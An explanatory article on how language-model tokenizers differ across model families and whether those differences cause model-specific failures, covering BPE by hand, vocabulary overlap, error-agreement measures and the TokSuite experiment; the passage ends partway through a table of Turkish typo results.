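# Tokenizer differences as a source of model-specific failures

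## What a tokenizer does and when a failure belongs to it

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens, the units a language model works with, and gives each token a number. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a group of digits or a single byte. The model's output is also a series of numbers, which the tokenizer converts back into text. Developers build their own tokenizers or reuse one from an earlier model, so two models may receive the same sentence split into different tokens.

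Some language model errors seem to come from how the tokenizer cuts text. A familiar example is miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Researchers have also linked tokenizers to wrong sums, to the higher cost of using a model in some languages, and to glitch tokens, which are odd strings that a given model cannot repeat. An error is tokenizer-specific if models that share a tokenizer tend to make it, models with a different tokenizer do not, and cutting the same text differently changes the result. This is much harder to show than to suspect, because models with different tokenizers nearly always differ in many other ways.

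### From text to numbers and back

When someone types a question, the tokenizer turns the text into a sequence of token IDs, which are whole numbers that point to entries in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each ID selects one row from a table of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the model learned in training. From then on, the model works only with embeddings. Its layers adjust them based on the surrounding tokens, and the last layer produces a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The software picks one entry, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again to get the next. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) describes this loop at the start of a comparison of tokenizers.

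A token's ID carries no meaning of its own. In an example from *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), "cat" might be number 5847 and "dog" number 8392. The numbers don't show that the two animals are related or that "cat" starts with a c. The model learns that the words are related because their tokens appear in similar contexts, but it has to learn spelling indirectly, from training text that happens to spell words out. If a token hardly ever occurs in the training text, the model barely learns its embedding, which is the usual cause of glitch tokens.

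### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Most current tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE), introduced in 1994 as a way to compress files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for machine translation because the systems of the time had vocabularies of only 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not produce any others. The method starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for a set number of merges. To split a new word into tokens, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them.

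Two tiny samples, adapted from the toy dictionary of Sennrich and colleagues, are enough to show how tokenizers come apart. (The original also attaches an end-of-word mark to each word; leaving it out keeps the counting short.)

Corpus A contains "low" five times and "lowest" twice. The pairs l+o and o+w each occur 7 times, while w+e, e+s and s+t each occur twice. Ties go to the pair that appeared first, so the first merge joins l+o into *lo*. After a recount, lo+w is the most frequent pair, with 7 occurrences, so the second merge makes *low*. With these two merges, "lowest" becomes low|e|s|t.

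Corpus B contains "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pairs e+s and s+t each occur 9 times, and no other pair occurs more than 6 times. The first merge makes *es*. The most frequent pair is then es+t, with 9 occurrences, so the second merge makes *est*. This tokenizer splits "lowest" into l|o|w|est.

Both cuts have four tokens but share none. A model trained with tokenizer A receives the same token for "low" and for the start of "lowest", followed by three single letters. A model trained with tokenizer B receives the ending that "lowest" shares with "newest" as one token, so it never gets that word's s or t as a separate letter. The two models therefore start from different information when asked which letter comes last. Neither list of merges is mistaken, because each records what was frequent in its sample. Real tokenizers reflect their samples in the same way. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş,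 Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tokenizer trained on web pages full of the typo "teh" is more likely to give it its own token than one trained on edited prose.

The vocabulary size is the number of base symbols plus the number of merges. If the base symbols are the 256 possible bytes, each toy tokenizer has 258 entries. Barolo gives 50,000 to 200,000 as typical for real tokenizers. A larger vocabulary keeps more rare words whole and shortens sequences, but it requires a bigger embedding table and includes entries that the model rarely processes.

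Corpus B contains no l and no o, so a tokenizer limited to the characters in that sample could not have tokenized "lowest". Byte fallback prevents this by including all 256 bytes in the vocabulary. Every Unicode character is a sequence of bytes, so any string can then be tokenized, though the result may be long. Without byte fallback, a tokenizer may be unable to represent some characters. Altıntaş and colleagues mention, for example, that the tokenizer of T5, an older Google model, cannot represent curly braces, which makes T5 a poor fit for many programming languages. This failure clearly belongs to the tokenizer, since the braces never reach the model.

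Before BPE runs, most tokenizers apply pre-tokenization, a set of rules that split the text at spaces, punctuation or digits. BPE cannot merge across these splits, so in most tokenizers "New York" cannot become one token, however often it occurs. The rules differ between developers. GPT-2's tokenizer always splits "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while the tokenizer of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, allows BPE to keep it whole. Rules for digits also differ, which affects arithmetic.

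### One string, many tokenizations

Tokenizer A always cuts "lowest" as low|e|s|t, but its vocabulary would also allow lo|w|e|s|t and l|o|w|e|s|t. All three sequences decode to the same six letters. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, write the full set of possibilities for a string *x* as

T(x) = { t ∈ V* : decode(t) = x },

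where V* is the set of all finite sequences of vocabulary entries. The one member of this set that the tokenizer actually produces is the canonical tokenization. The rest grow exponentially with length. If a text contains "lowest" ten times, tokenizer A's vocabulary allows 3 to the power 10, or 59,049, ways of cutting just those ten words, and the tokenizer only ever uses one.

The canonical cut may differ from the one a person would choose. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from GPT-2. The model's vocabulary contains both "Th" and "ing", but the canonical form of "Thing" is T|hing because BPE applies its merges in a fixed order rather than looking for the longest match. During ordinary training, a model sees only canonical sequences. However, a researcher with access to the model can bypass the tokenizer and feed in a different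 cut of the same text, without changing the model.

### Why it matters whether models fail together

If many services rely on a few models, one easy safeguard is to ask a second model and compare the answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses this comparison to flag likely errors without needing the right answer. The method depends on the models failing on different inputs. If a tokenizer causes only one model to fail, the answers differ and someone can investigate, but the comparison misses errors where both models give the same wrong answer. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which ran many models on the same application, concludes that disagreement is strong evidence that something needs checking, while agreement is weak evidence of correctness.

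The share of errors that can be caught by comparing models varies widely with the task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had three frontier models of 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7) check whether other systems' work met a list of requirements. Their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks, so a second opinion is worth having on such checks. A second opinion was much less useful on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, against 0.905 for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not reliably select it.

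Economists and computer scientists call the general problem algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the "component sharing hypothesis", which holds that systems built from the same parts will fail the same people. Tokenizers are one such part, and developers do share them. Meta's OPT models, for example, use GPT-2's tokenizer. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the most prominent objection to monoculture, that a single hiring algorithm shuts more people out of work, fails because the number of jobs stays the same whichever algorithm fills them. But they accept the narrower point that a diverse set of algorithms carries more information than one algorithm of equal quality, and the concern about tokenizers depends only on that point.

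### Three tests

The shared-tokenizer test checks whether models that share a tokenizer fail in the same way. It is easy to run, since developers often keep one tokenizer for a whole series; Roberts and colleagues list a single one for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A positive result is weak evidence that the tokenizer is responsible, because such models also come from one company and probably from similar data. A negative result is more informative, because if two models receive identical tokens and only one of them fails, tokenization alone cannot explain the failure.

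Testing models with other tokenizers helps distinguish failures caused by tokenization in general from failures specific to one tokenizer, which people often confuse. Nearly every tokenizer in use hides letters inside larger units. If models with quite different tokenizers all miscount the same letters, tokenization may well be the cause, but the failure isn't specific to any one tokenizer, and swapping one of these models for another will not help.

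The re-cutting test splits the same text into different tokens and checks whether the result changes. Because it holds the model and the text fixed, it comes closest to showing a cause. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to small open models of 2024. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given a thousand additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100|000|0. Grouping them from the right instead, as 1|000|000, raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%. On a letter-counting task, splitting the words into single letters raised accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5%. The number of errors thus fell by about half in arithmetic and about a fifth in counting. Missing letters can't explain the counting errors that remained, because the model received each letter separately.

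If a better cut repairs an error, the canonical cut was at least part of the cause. A drop in performance under random cuts shows only that the model is adapted to its own tokenizer. Zheng and colleagues found smaller drops than one might expect. With random cuts in English, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, from Alibaba, kept on average 93.4% of its score over 20 benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7%, and OLMo-2-7B, from the research institute Ai2, kept 73.1%. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the exercise in 27 languages. Llama-3.1-8B lost on average 23.7% of its score, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4%, and Google's Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Losses were largest in languages that the tokenizer cuts into small pieces.

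Splitting text into different tokens at inference doesn't change the fact that the model learned everything from canonical tokens. Finding out how a different tokenizer would have affected the model from the start requires retraining it.

### What else could explain the pattern

Training data is the most obvious alternative explanation for a failure. Altıntaş and colleagues warn against judging the tokenizers of Qwen 3 and Llama 3 by comparing the two models, since the models also differ in data, length of training and architecture. A model that gets Turkish words wrong may have a tokenizer that splits them into too many pieces, or it may have been trained on little Turkish text. The two problems tend to occur together, because developers who collect little text in a language also train the tokenizer on little of it.

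Model size also makes it harder to attribute a failure to the tokenizer. A larger model can memorise the spelling of more tokens, so it may succeed where a smaller model in the same family, with the same tokenizer, fails.

Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, can determine whether a model handles unusual tokenization. Zheng and colleagues fed text letter by letter to models before and after this stage. The raw versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 produced garbled text such as "I aam glade tio hear", while the post-trained versions answered fluently with the same tokenizer. The researchers trace most of the gain to instruction tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of requests and good answers. They propose that both versions treat the odd tokens as misspellings, and that a raw model continues in the style of its input.

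Finally, the other-tokenizer test can be misled by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. A student model may copy its teacher's mistakes even though its own tokenizer splits the text differently, and the test would then wrongly rule out the teacher's tokenizer as the cause. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, call annotation by models an attractive alternative to slow and expensive human work, so such copying is likely. Outsiders can rarely check for it, because makers of closed models usually keep the details of their training data private.

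### Measuring error agreement

Counting how often two models agree is a poor way to find shared failures, because good models agree whenever both are right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore look only at the questions that both models get wrong, and ask how often the wrong answers coincide:

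A = (questions on which both give the same wrong answer) / (questions on which both are wrong)

This needs a chance baseline, C. With *k* options, two models that pick at random among the wrong ones coincide with probability 1/(k − 1), which is one third for four options. Error agreement is then the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

E = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the two models always make the same mistake.

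Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions. Each gets 200 wrong, and they both miss 90 of the same questions. On 60 of those 90, they choose the same wrong option, so A = 60/90 = 0.67. Chance would have given 30 matches, a rate of 0.33, so E = (0.67 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.5. Kim and colleagues found agreement well above this kind of baseline on two large leaderboards.

E doesn't measure how often the models fail together. In the example, both fail on 90 questions, whereas independent models would both fail on 40. This joint failure count can be more informative about tokenizers, since a bad split may make two models fail on the same word but give different wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) combines the two measures by dividing the number of matching wrong answers by the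 number of questions that at least one model gets wrong. In the example, this gives 60/310, or about 0.19, before correcting for chance.

Choosing the baseline takes the most judgement, because some wrong options attract more answers than others. If one of the three attracts 70% of wrong answers and the others 15% each, two wrong answers match by chance 53.5% of the time, and E in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.28. Tieman and Markou use the answers of all the other models in their sample to estimate how popular each question's wrong options are. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, also include each question's difficulty in the baseline. Much of the excess agreement that earlier studies had reported then shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative. But when they fitted the same baseline to OpenAI's models alone, the excess agreement among those models became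 indistinguishable from noise, because any question they all got wrong now counted as hard. A comparison restricted to models with one tokenizer would have the same problem, because words that the tokenizer splits badly would count as hard words.

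## Comparing vocabularies: how much the tokenizers in use differ

Developers use different tokenizers, but there are far fewer tokenizers than models. *Qtok* (2024) compared 58 models and found 13 distinct tokenizers among them. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) found that Qwen2.5 and its programming version, Qwen2.5-Coder, have exactly the same vocabulary. But Llama 3 and Llama 4 share less than half of their vocabulary, even though they have a common name and both come from Meta.

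### The main families

Anyone can check a vocabulary's size if the developer publishes the tokenizer file. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists sizes from the files of most large model families. The figure for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 comes from Baseten's *Kimi-K2.6 fast tokenizer (no custom code)*, an unofficial conversion of Moonshot's file. Counts for the same tokenizer vary slightly depending on whether they include special tokens, such as the markers between a user's message and the model's reply. Llama 3, for example, has 128,000 entries without special tokens and 128,256 with them.

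| Developer and models | Vocabulary size | Algorithm | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 199,998 | BPE | Own, published as o200k_base |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 to 4.5 | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Google, Gemma 3 | 262,144 | BPE | Own, related to Gemini's |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 200,000 | BPE | Unclear; Llama 3 extended an OpenAI vocabulary |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | 131,072 | BPE | Own, probably the one introduced with Mistral Nemo |
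| Alibaba, Qwen3 | 151,643 | BPE | Extended from OpenAI's cl100k_base |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | BPE | No reuse reported |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 | 163,584 | BPE | No reuse reported |
| Z.ai, GLM | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Some closed models have public tokenizers. OpenAI releases its tokenizer files so that customers can estimate what a request will cost. Anthropic did the same for Claude 1 and 2 but has not released Claude 3's tokenizer, as Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Data Mixture Inference*. Roberts and colleagues could therefore only estimate how Claude 3 to 4.5 tokenize text. Anthropic has since introduced another tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7. GLM's row is empty because neither Roberts and colleagues nor *Incremental BPE Tokenization* covers it.

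Vocabularies of the same size can contain different tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.1 both have exactly 128,000 entries, but the 99th percentile of token length is 15 in one and 17 in the other, so the entries must differ.

### Borrowed vocabularies

OpenAI reused GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3, adding only 24 tokens made of spaces, and Meta used it for OPT. The tokenizer of GPT-NeoX, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, was also popular. Altıntaş and colleagues report that EleutherAI's later Pythia models use it, as does MPT-7B-8k, an open model from MosaicML.

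For more recent models, the important predecessor is cl100k_base, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-3.5 and kept for GPT-4. Meta used one 32,000-entry vocabulary for the first two generations of Llama, which *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) describes as poor for non-European languages. Hayase and colleagues found that for Llama 3, Meta copied all 100,000 merges of OpenAI's tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own. The vocabulary sizes match this exactly, since 256 bytes and 100,000 merges make up the 100,256 entries of cl100k_base, and another 27,744 bring the total to 128,000. About 78% of Llama 3's vocabulary therefore comes from OpenAI's tokenizer.

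Meta's additions helped some languages but not others. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) compared token counts for translations of the same sentences. For Hindi, GPT-4's tokenizer used 4.83 times as many tokens as for English, and Llama 3's used 2.56 times as many. For Telugu, the ratio was 8.44 with both tokenizers, so switching from GPT-4 to Llama 3 probably would not have fixed badly split Telugu text.

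Alibaba built Qwen's tokenizer similarly. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), the developers started from OpenAI's cl100k_base, added common Chinese characters and words as well as words from other languages, and split numbers into single digits. The resulting vocabulary had about 152,000 entries. Roberts and colleagues list one tokenizer for Qwen1.5 through Qwen3, so this account probably still holds for Qwen3. If the developers kept every cl100k_base entry, those would make up 66% of Qwen3's vocabulary, but the report gives no figure. *Qtok* also groups Qwen with Llama 3, as expected from their common source.

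Other developers have also built on cl100k_base. The *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024) describes a Chinese model whose developers extended cl100k_base to 158,000 entries, and Churchill and Skiena report that Ai2 based OLMo 2's vocabulary on it.

The origin of Llama 4's vocabulary is harder to trace. It has 200,000 entries, suspiciously close to the 199,998 in OpenAI's newer o200k_base, but Meta did not copy the whole list, because the 99th percentile of token length is 21 for Llama 4 and 19 for o200k_base. Meta may have borrowed part of it or just picked a round number.

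### How much the lists overlap

Researchers often compare two vocabularies, A and B, by their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared entries divided by the number of entries that appear in either list:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This measure, J, is lower when the vocabularies differ in size. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) found 13,324 of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, or 42%, in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Because GPT-4o has 200,019 entries by that count, J is only 0.06. Mistral's early tokenizer, which is about as large as Llama 2's, contains 24,184 of Llama 2's tokens, or 76%, and J is 0.60. Two vocabularies said to "barely overlap" may therefore just differ greatly in size.

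Tokenizers also mark the space before a word with different symbols, which can distort the comparison. Two vocabularies that both contain "the" with a space in front may appear to disagree. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) removed these symbols and found that recent open model families often share more than 60% of their entries. Churchill and Skiena also removed them and found that GPT-4o's vocabulary contains most of the entries in most of the nine other vocabularies they studied. Many vocabularies seem to share a core set of entries and differ mainly in what they add to it.

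The order of a tokenizer's merges reveals some of what its developer trained it on. In the toy example from the previous section, corpus A contains the pair l+o 7 times and e+s twice, while corpus B contains e+s 9 times and no l+o. Suppose a developer mixes *a* copies of corpus A with *b* copies of corpus B, and the first merge is e+s. Then the e+s count, 2*a* + 9*b*, must be at least the l+o count, 7*a*, so the mixture can hold no more than 1.8 copies of A for each copy of B. Every later merge adds another limit. Hayase and colleagues combined thousands of these limits to estimate the training data of real tokenizers.

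Researchers estimated that 99% of the text sample used to train GPT-2's tokenizer was English. For GPT-3.5's tokenizer, 63% of the sample was computer code, and for GPT-4o's, 39% was text in languages other than English. Mistral Nemo's tokenizer had the largest share of such text, at 47%. The sample behind Llama 3's extra merges was 48% non-English text and 30% code. The method was very accurate on tokenizers the researchers had trained on known mixtures, but less accurate when their reference texts came from a different kind of source.

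The software used to train a tokenizer also affects its vocabulary. *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* (2023) ran BPE in two popular libraries and got vocabularies with an overlap of only 0.76 in English and 0.62 across several languages, probably because the libraries prepare text differently. The choice of algorithm can have a larger effect. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) compared five English vocabularies of 128,000 entries and found that methods that build tokens up from small pieces gave similar vocabularies, while methods that start from a large list and remove entries produced many more tokens of their own. All the known tokenizers in the table use BPE, so differences in algorithm are largely missing from current models.

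### Why shared entries can still give different cuts

Two tokenizers with the same vocabulary may split a word differently if they learned their merges in a different order. Suppose both have the tokens l, o, w, lo and ow. The tokenizer that learned l+o first splits "low" into lo|w, while the one that learned o+w first splits it into l|ow.

Two programs can split the same text differently even when they use the same ordered list of merges. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* describes a tokenizer with two merges, aa+a and a+a, in that order of priority. Given "aaaa", a program that goes through the list once skips aa+a because there is no aa yet, then applies a+a and ends with aa|aa. SentencePiece, a library from Google, always applies the highest-priority merge available. After making the first aa, it joins that to the next a and ends with aaa|a. Gemma 3's merges for runs of line breaks have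 this kind of conflict.

Pre-tokenization can also prevent a tokenizer from using a token in its vocabulary. The rules differ even between models from the same company. GPT-4's rules always split "I'll", while GPT-4o's can keep it whole. Llama 3 and Qwen both have tokenizers descended from cl100k_base, but Llama 3 groups digits in threes and Qwen makes each digit a separate token.

Tokenizers also differ in normalization, which rewrites characters before tokenization. Unicode can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. Qwen3's tokenizer turns the second form into the first. GPT-4o's and Llama 3's leave both unchanged, so two words that look identical on screen can reach the model as different tokens. Some older tokenizers lose information at this stage. Those of multilingual BERT and XGLM, for example, reduce any run of spaces or tabs to a single space,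 which destroys the indentation that Python code depends on.

### What happens to actual text

Roberts and colleagues illustrate these differences with single words. "Antidisestablishmentarianism" becomes nine tokens in Llama 1 and 2, an estimated eight or nine in Claude 4.5, seven in Mistral's newer tokenizer, and six in GPT-5 and Qwen. It becomes five in DeepSeek-V3, Gemini and Grok, and four in Fuyu, a smaller model. The ranking depends on the word. The Hawaiian name of a reef fish, *humuhumunukunukuāpuaʻa*, becomes 11 tokens in Qwen and Gemini, 10 in DeepSeek-V3 and 9 in Grok.

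The researchers then measured ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text, using 50 samples of at least 1,000 characters for each kind. They calculated a compression ratio by dividing the number of characters by the number of tokens. On essays, technical papers, code, web pages, financial tables and random identifiers, the gap between the highest and lowest ratios was roughly 20% to 50%. On emoji and the digits of pi it reached 100%, so one tokenizer needed twice as many tokens as another for the same text. If tokenizer differences do cause model-specific failures, unusual strings are a more promising place to look for them than ordinary English prose.

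The results also undermine the common rule that a token is about three quarters of a word. Over the 10,000 most frequent English words, DeepSeek's and Mistral's tokenizers averaged closer to 0.6 words per token. Claude's and Gemini's stayed well above 0.75 for the first 5,000 of those words. For words picked at random from a dictionary, the averages fell to between 0.35 and 0.45. Two models with the same advertised context limit (the number of tokens a model can handle at once) may therefore accept quite different amounts of text.

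Token counts don't show every difference, since two tokenizers may split a word into the same number of tokens without sharing any, as the toy pair did with "lowest". Splitting a word into fewer tokens also doesn't necessarily cause a better answer. Roberts and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the coordinates of 48,000 towns and cities and found smaller errors for names with higher compression ratios. They attribute this to well-known names appearing more often in training data, which helps both the tokenizer and the model.

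### How many independent designs there are

The main tokenizer families differ little in method. Every tokenizer in the table with a known algorithm uses BPE, and developers borrow pre-tokenization rules as well as vocabularies. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, Llama 3.2 uses GPT-4's rules, Qwen3 uses the same rules but splits numbers into single digits, and the tokenizer that Mistral introduced with Mistral Nemo uses a close variant of GPT-4o's rules. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) finds that Qwen and two tokenizers from smaller Chinese developers, MiniCPM5 and MiniMax, all use byte-level BPE in the style of GPT-2, with the same 256 single-byte entries under different ID numbers.

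Vocabularies vary more. Seven of the nine families in the table have a vocabulary of known size, and no two sizes match, so there are at least seven different vocabularies. Qwen's descends from an OpenAI list, so the seven are not all independent. The merge orders of Google's and Mistral's vocabularies suggest that each was built from its own training sample. Counting OpenAI and Qwen as one line, there is good evidence for three independent designs.

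DeepSeek and Kimi probably bring the number of independent designs to five. The evidence for these two is weaker, since it consists of their differing vocabulary sizes and the lack of any reported borrowing. A different size doesn't rule out copying, because Llama 3's vocabulary also differed in size from the one it copied. Llama 4, Claude and GLM could each add one more, so the nine families represent between five and eight designs, though nobody outside Anthropic can check Claude's vocabulary.

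## A controlled experiment: fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizer

Comparing vocabularies shows that two models' tokenizers may split the same sentence differently, but not whether this makes the models' answers worse. Testing this requires training the same model several times and changing only the tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues did this for TokSuite, a set of fourteen models and about 5,000 test questions that they released in December 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

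The tokenizer made a large difference on a few kinds of text, such as words written in decorative Unicode characters. On most other kinds of text, the models did about equally badly, and the gaps between tokenizers were often no larger than the gap between two training runs with the same tokenizer.

### One recipe, fourteen tokenizers

All fourteen models have the architecture of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, with about one billion parameters outside the embedding table. The researchers trained each model for 100,000 steps, or roughly 100 billion tokens, of which 40 billion were English and 15 billion each were Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The documents came from the same sources in the same order for every model.

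Twelve of the tokenizers come from well-known models: GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3, Gemma 2, BLOOM, Microsoft's Phi-3, Cohere's Aya, Mistral Nemo (whose tokenizer is called Tekken), Comma (trained on openly licensed text), and two older multilingual models, Google's mBERT and Meta's XGLM. The two unusual ones are Google's ByT5, which has no learned vocabulary and reads raw bytes, and TokenMonster, which looks ahead before splitting the text and has 32,000 tokens drawn only from English text. Each model is named after its tokenizer, so TokSuite's "GPT-4o" is a small model that shares only its tokenizer with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

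A model starts training with random weights, and different starting weights produce a somewhat different model. Two models with different vocabularies can't normally start from the same weights, because the rows of their embedding tables stand for different tokens. The researchers solved this with a "super vocabulary", which combines the entries of all fourteen tokenizers and treats entries with the same bytes as one. They drew one random embedding for each entry and gave each model the embeddings for its own tokens.

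The two toy tokenizers from the first section illustrate this. Each has 256 bytes and two merges (*lo* and *low* for A, *es* and *est* for B), so the pooled list has 260 entries. Both models start with the same embedding for "l" and the same weights in the remaining layers, but only model A receives an embedding for *low*. Training then changes the embeddings in each model separately, so the method equalizes only the starting point.

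### The questions and the measure

The benchmark is based on 40 easy multiple-choice completions, such as "The capital of France is", in all five languages, plus 20 questions on arithmetic and 44 on science. The researchers tested candidate questions on their own models and kept those that more than 70% of the models got right. Native speakers then altered the questions to reflect how real text varies, using changes such as typos, missing or added accents, letters from the wrong keyboard, and Chinese in Latin script. The resulting 4,941 items include 1,180 in the general English set and only 485 in the Chinese one.

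The evaluation software calculates each option's probability as a continuation, divides the logarithm of that probability by the option's length in bytes, and takes the option with the highest result as the model's answer. The model doesn't write out an answer itself. Dividing by bytes avoids giving a tokenizer an advantage or disadvantage because of the number of tokens in the answer.

For each kind of alteration, the researchers report the relative accuracy drop:

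drop = (accuracy on clean questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on clean questions

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a drop of 0.25. A negative drop means the model did better on the altered text.

This measure makes weak models look better. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so a model with low initial accuracy has less room to fall. In a side experiment, the researchers applied a method by Phan and colleagues that converts a token model's predictions into predictions about single bytes, without retraining. The Gemma 2 model's average drop fell from 0.26 to 0.17, but its accuracy on clean questions also fell, from 0.86 to 0.65. Multiplying the averages gives a rough accuracy on altered questions of 0.64 (0.86 × 0.74) before the conversion and 0.54 (0.65 × 0.83) after it, so the converted model probably got fewer altered questions right.

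The selection of questions also inflates the drops a little. Some models will have answered a clean question correctly by luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to the altered version, so a small drop would appear even if the alterations did no harm.

### The average drops

The average in the table counts eleven categories of alteration equally. Noise covers typos, scanning errors and misplaced spaces, among other things.

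| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Accuracy on clean questions | Average drop | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Unicode styling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| BLOOM | 250,680 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| ByT5 | 259 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Comma | 64,000 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
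| mBERT | 110,000 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Phi-3 | 32,064 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3 | 151,646 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Aya | 255,029 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
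| Tekken | 130,000 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| All models | | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

TokenMonster has the smallest average drop, 0.17, and the other thirteen models lie between 0.22 and 0.27. To see how much of this could be chance, Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama 3.2 model twice more from different random starts. The three runs had average drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27, so a gap of 0.03 can appear without any change of tokenizer. Single categories varied more. On mathematics in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, the three runs ranged from 0.09 to 0.19, while the fourteen tokenizers ranged from 0.14 to 0.29. The researchers report that most differences between tokenizers are statistically significant, but their tests measure variation across questions, not how much a model would change if it were trained again. Most of the ranking below TokenMonster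 therefore deserves little weight.

TokenMonster's lead is surprising because its vocabulary is small and contains only English. The researchers suspect that consistency helps. Many tokenizers have one token for "hello" and another for "hello" with a space in front, and Gemma 2 has further tokens for capitalized forms. TokenMonster merges these variants, so the same word reaches the model in fewer forms. But TokenMonster also has the lowest accuracy on clean questions. The same rough multiplication gives it an accuracy of 0.63 on altered questions, against 0.64 for Llama 3.2 and 0.67 for XGLM, so it handles altered text only about as well as the others. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), which reanalyses the released models, compared two rules for scoring answers and found that the choice of rule changed the results only for TokenMonster and BLOOM. TokenMonster's position may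 therefore depend partly on the scoring rule.

ByT5 did best on English spelling and grammar mistakes, with a drop of 0.04 compared with an average of 0.11. Newer byte-level designs were not as strong across this benchmark. ByT5's inputs are long, at 4.4 tokens per word in English and 7.7 in Farsi.

Noise caused a drop of 0.15 in English and 0.21 in the other languages. Part of that gap comes from one Chinese test, which rewrites the question in Latin letters without spaces and caused a drop of 0.53. Typing errors allow a fairer comparison because the benchmark has them in all five languages. They caused drops of 0.18 in English and Italian, 0.19 in Chinese, 0.24 in Turkish and 0.26 in Farsi.

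### A misplaced space in Turkish

The usual explanation for damage from noise is that an error breaks a familiar token into unfamiliar pieces. Altıntaş and colleagues illustrate this with the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"), which becomes "güns ayısı" if someone types the space one letter too late. The table shows how six tokenizers split both versions and how much each model's performance dropped on Turkish typos in general.

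| Tokenizer | gün sayısı | güns ayısı | Drop on Turkish typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | gün / sayısı | gün / s / ay / ısı | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 | gün / sayısı | gü / ns / ay / ısı | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 | g / ü / n / say / ı / s / ı | the same seven pieces as Comma's | 0.22 |
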